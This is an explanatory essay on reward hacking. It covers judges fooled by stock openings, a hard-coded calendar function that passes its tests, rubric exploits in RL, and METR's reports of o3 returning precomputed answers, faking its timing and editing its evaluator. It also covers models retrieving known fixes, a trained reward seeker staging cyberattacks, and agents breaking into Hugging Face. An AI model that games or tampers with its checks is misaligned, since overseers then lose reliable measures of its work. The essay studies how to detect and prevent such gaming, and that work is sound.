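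Zhao and colleagues' repair was a simple form of adversarial training. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong, and added them to the 160,000 examples used to train an existing judge. Labelling took little work because an opening sentence almost never contains the answer. Training on the added examples hardly changed the judge's agreement with people.

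The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the extra examples. Ordinary training as a judge had already produced most of the improvement over general-purpose models. The results also come from ten fixed responses rather than a new search against the retrained judge.

Simpler fixes were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the large Qwen model's average error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference answer, cut the large model's error on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, its error fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see the question to grade those answers.

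### A correct but incomplete checker

Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns the number of days in any month of the modern calendar. The checker runs four tests: February 2023 should give 28, February 2024 should give 29, April 2023 should give 30, and December 2023 should give 31. A model submits this:

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if (year, month) == (2023, 2):
        return 28
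    if (year, month) == (2024, 2):
        return 29
    if (year, month) == (2023, 4):
        return 30
    return 31
```

The program passes all four tests. The checker made no mistake, since each expected result is correct and the program produces it. But the calendar repeats every 400 years, or 4,800 months, and the program is right for only 2,803 of those months (58%). Most of its correct answers are for the seven months with 31 days.

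A program written in good faith might treat every fourth year as a leap year, overlooking exceptions such as 1900. It would get three Februaries wrong out of 4,800 months. It would also pass all four tests and earn the same reward, so training would not favor it.

What would it mean for the checker to be adversarially robust? If $T(f) = 1$ means that program $f$ passes and $g$ is the function the developer wants, the natural requirement is

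$$T(f) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = g(x) \text{ for every input } x,$$

for every program the model could write. No fixed list of tests can meet this unless it covers every input, because a model can always store the expected results in a table. For this function a checker could in fact try all 4,800 months. For a compiler or a website it could not.

Hidden tests on random inputs are the usual fix. Testing ten random months would expose the special-cased program more than 99% of the time. But the program with the leap-year mistake has a better than even chance of passing a thousand such tests. To catch it, a tester has to look for awkward cases such as February 1900, which is again adversarial search, aimed at the submitted program.

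This search needs a correct answer for each input it finds, and sometimes nobody has decided what that answer is. For example, a function asked for month 13 could return an error or treat it as January of the next year. Until the developer chooses, $g$ is undefined for that input, so robustness is undefined there too.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the same problem in large programming projects. Coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps, receive a written specification and visible tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests then combine the features as a real user might. An agent that has met the specification should pass both, so the benchmark uses the gap between the two pass rates as its measure of gaming. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. One submission was a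 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, much like the calendar function above. (Some of the gap must be honest error, like the leap-year mistake, since combining features is harder than writing them separately.)

Hidden tests may add less when the exploit is obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming problems in which they could easily hard-code the expected results or edit the test files. A language model that read the agents' work detected clear cases very well, and hidden tests improved on it only slightly. The studies are consistent, because a reader can spot a table of stored answers in a short program much more easily than a missing interaction between two features in a large one.

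Developers also test models on programming problems that have no honest solution, so that any pass is an exploit. Anthropic reported such a test in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's own tests of the model. According to the digest *Reward Hacking*, the model had the lowest exploit rates of the models compared, 37.5% and 20.0% in the two conditions tested. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, but they show that exploiting tests remained common when nothing else would pass.

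### Rubrics can fail in both ways

A rubric gives each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$. The judge decides whether the answer meets it ($s_k = 1$) or not ($s_k = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The judge can be wrong about $s_k$, or the list can leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. During training, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement between the judge and the panel had to come from the marking.

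At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had started counting as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They also asked strong models, which did not see the rubric, to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's on a seven-point scale.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
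| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality without the rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

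With the weaker judge, most of the credit the policy was learning to earn by the end of training was undeserved, according to the panel. In about a third of these cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when only one was met. The stronger judge gave undeserved credit in about a seventh as many cases, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker judge to about the same degree as the small policy did.

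A better judge helps, and this part of the problem fits the robustness framing. But the last two rows of the table are negative even for the better judge. In medicine, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers for 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

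Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from what the rubrics contain. In a sample of 500 prompts, about 90% of the weight was on things an answer should include, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria of the form "mentions X" and one that says "contains no false claims", all with equal weight. An accurate answer that mentions five of the nine scores 0.6, while a long answer that mentions all nine and includes three falsehoods scores 0.9. Even a perfectly accurate judge would rank the long answer higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about omitted attributes predicts this kind of failure, although here accuracy has a small weight instead of none.

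The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, with only one training run per configuration. The models that preferred the shorter answers are themselves proxies, so their preferences might be mistaken too.

The distinction is useful for choosing a repair. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This may stop a policy from relying on a few generous criteria, but no subset will penalize padding if the full rubric doesn't. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies errors in the judge by planting known biases in it. This makes it possible to see when the policy starts to exploit a bias, which is hard to establish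 when several unknown biases act together.

### Changing the score instead of the work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a different kind of exploit when it tested o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program whose output the scoring system would compare with a known correct result. o3's program found and returned the result that the scoring system had already computed. It also interfered with the timing so that it appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 changed the evaluator to always report a perfect score.

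In these cases the proxy may have no errors. Even if the scoring function scores every program correctly, an agent can still gain by changing the function's input or what the system records afterwards. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes also changes the input, so that no mess is visible.

The repair is a matter of computer security. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) explains that the widely used coding benchmark SWE-bench trusted test results from an environment that the submitted code could modify, and that a submission could exploit this to pass almost every task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses a safer arrangement. Its agents can read and sometimes edit a scorer in their workspace, but a separate evaluator in an isolated environment recomputes the result on data the agents never see. A high workspace score that the isolated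 evaluator does not reproduce is good evidence of gaming.

Isolation also has to keep the model from looking up the answers. The coding-tool company Cursor examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that in 63% of them the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The retrieved fixes were presumably good code, and someone who just wants the bug gone might be happy with them. Retrieving them was gaming only because it defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure skill.

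METR found reward hacking of all kinds, including tampering, in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%, and on one of those tasks it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher there because RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder. Both figures may be too low, since METR's detection methods missed some cases.

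### Can stress tests detect gaming?

An evaluator stress test changes an output in ways that shouldn't affect its quality, such as its formatting, and checks whether the score moves. If most of a policy's improvement disappears after such a change, the policy has probably learned to exploit the grader. Tiwari and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they reworded solutions.

The best-known figures for the method are weaker evidence than they look. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed game-playing and robot-control agents and had experts label 2,156 episodes. Their detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes that the experts called reward hacking, and 78.4% of the alarms were correct. In this first version of the paper, the figures are for six statistical detectors that flag things like sudden jumps in reward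 or unusual sequences of actions. A later version presents evaluator stress tests as the method but reports identical figures for these agents, so the figures can't be good evidence for both methods.

Two of the six detectors also compare the proxy with the true objective, and removing either one reduced the system's performance more than removing any of the other four. Developers who could measure the true objective during training would need a detector much less.

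Even if the reported accuracy is taken at face value, the detector would be hard to use on rare exploits. The experts labelled 21.3% of episodes as hacking, so the reported figures imply false alarms on about 6% of honest episodes. If hacking occurred in 0.7% of runs, as METR found for o3 on HCAST, only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Developers could still use alarms to choose which runs to read, as METR did with its own detectors, but they couldn't safely penalize a model based on an alarm.

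Stress tests work well for a judge that responds to style or to a stock opening. The equivalent for a program is to change the test inputs, which would catch the calendar function immediately. But stress tests would probably miss the gains from an incomplete rubric, because an answer that mentions nine topics still mentions them after rewording. They also can't detect tampering if the agent controls the returned score. A grader that passes before training may fail afterwards, as Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen reward model did, so the tests should use the trained policy's outputs.

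Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger grader. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the difference shrinks. In four runs, this measure's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. When training used the weak judge, the measure stopped improving at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's scores kept rising. The measure helps a developer decide when to stop training, but only by the standard of the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

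### Knowing what the user wants

The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no information that people wanted it to finish the race. METR points out that language models, by contrast, usually understand what the task is for. After o3 planned to return the precomputed answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. On one task, METR tried three added instructions, which were to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, and not to reward hack, and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned an exploit in a majority of runs. It also planned one in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists with real research. As far as METR knew, its human testers had done something similar only once, even though they were paid more for higher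 scores. However, people had other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

These results distinguish knowing what people want from being trained to do it, which discussions of misspecification often conflate. A model learns what people want largely by learning to predict human writing, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. Suppose that on a hard task, honest attempts pass 20% of the time and an exploit passes 90% of the time. The exploit earns the reward four and a half times as often, whether or not the model knows that the user would object. That knowledge affects behaviour only if something in training rewards acting on it. For tasks like these, developers need a training signal that favours doing what the user wants, because both they and the model already know what that is.

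Models don't always recognize that their exploits are unintended. On some tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits were what the user intended, and METR acknowledges that models may see some tests as games where unusual solutions are welcome. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. But it also reports that agents sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat and ignore it anyway.

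If training rewards exploits often enough, the model may come to pursue reward more generally. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Anthropic describes training a large model on 80 of its own production environments that it knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, but it behaved well in tests without an obvious grader. This bears on the disagreement between Greenblatt and Gleave about whether exploits do lasting harm. However, the training was far more permissive than a developer would choose, and the experiment doesn't show what a few uncorrected exploits would do.

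In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to do this mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

A developer who discovers an exploit can penalize the model for using it or change the grader so that the exploit no longer earns reward. METR's 2025 report recommends changing the grader, because a model that loses reward only when a monitor catches it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. This is close to the 2021 advice to look for loopholes and close them. But changing the grader removes the reward for one exploit at a time, and a model that has already learned to study its graders may find another.
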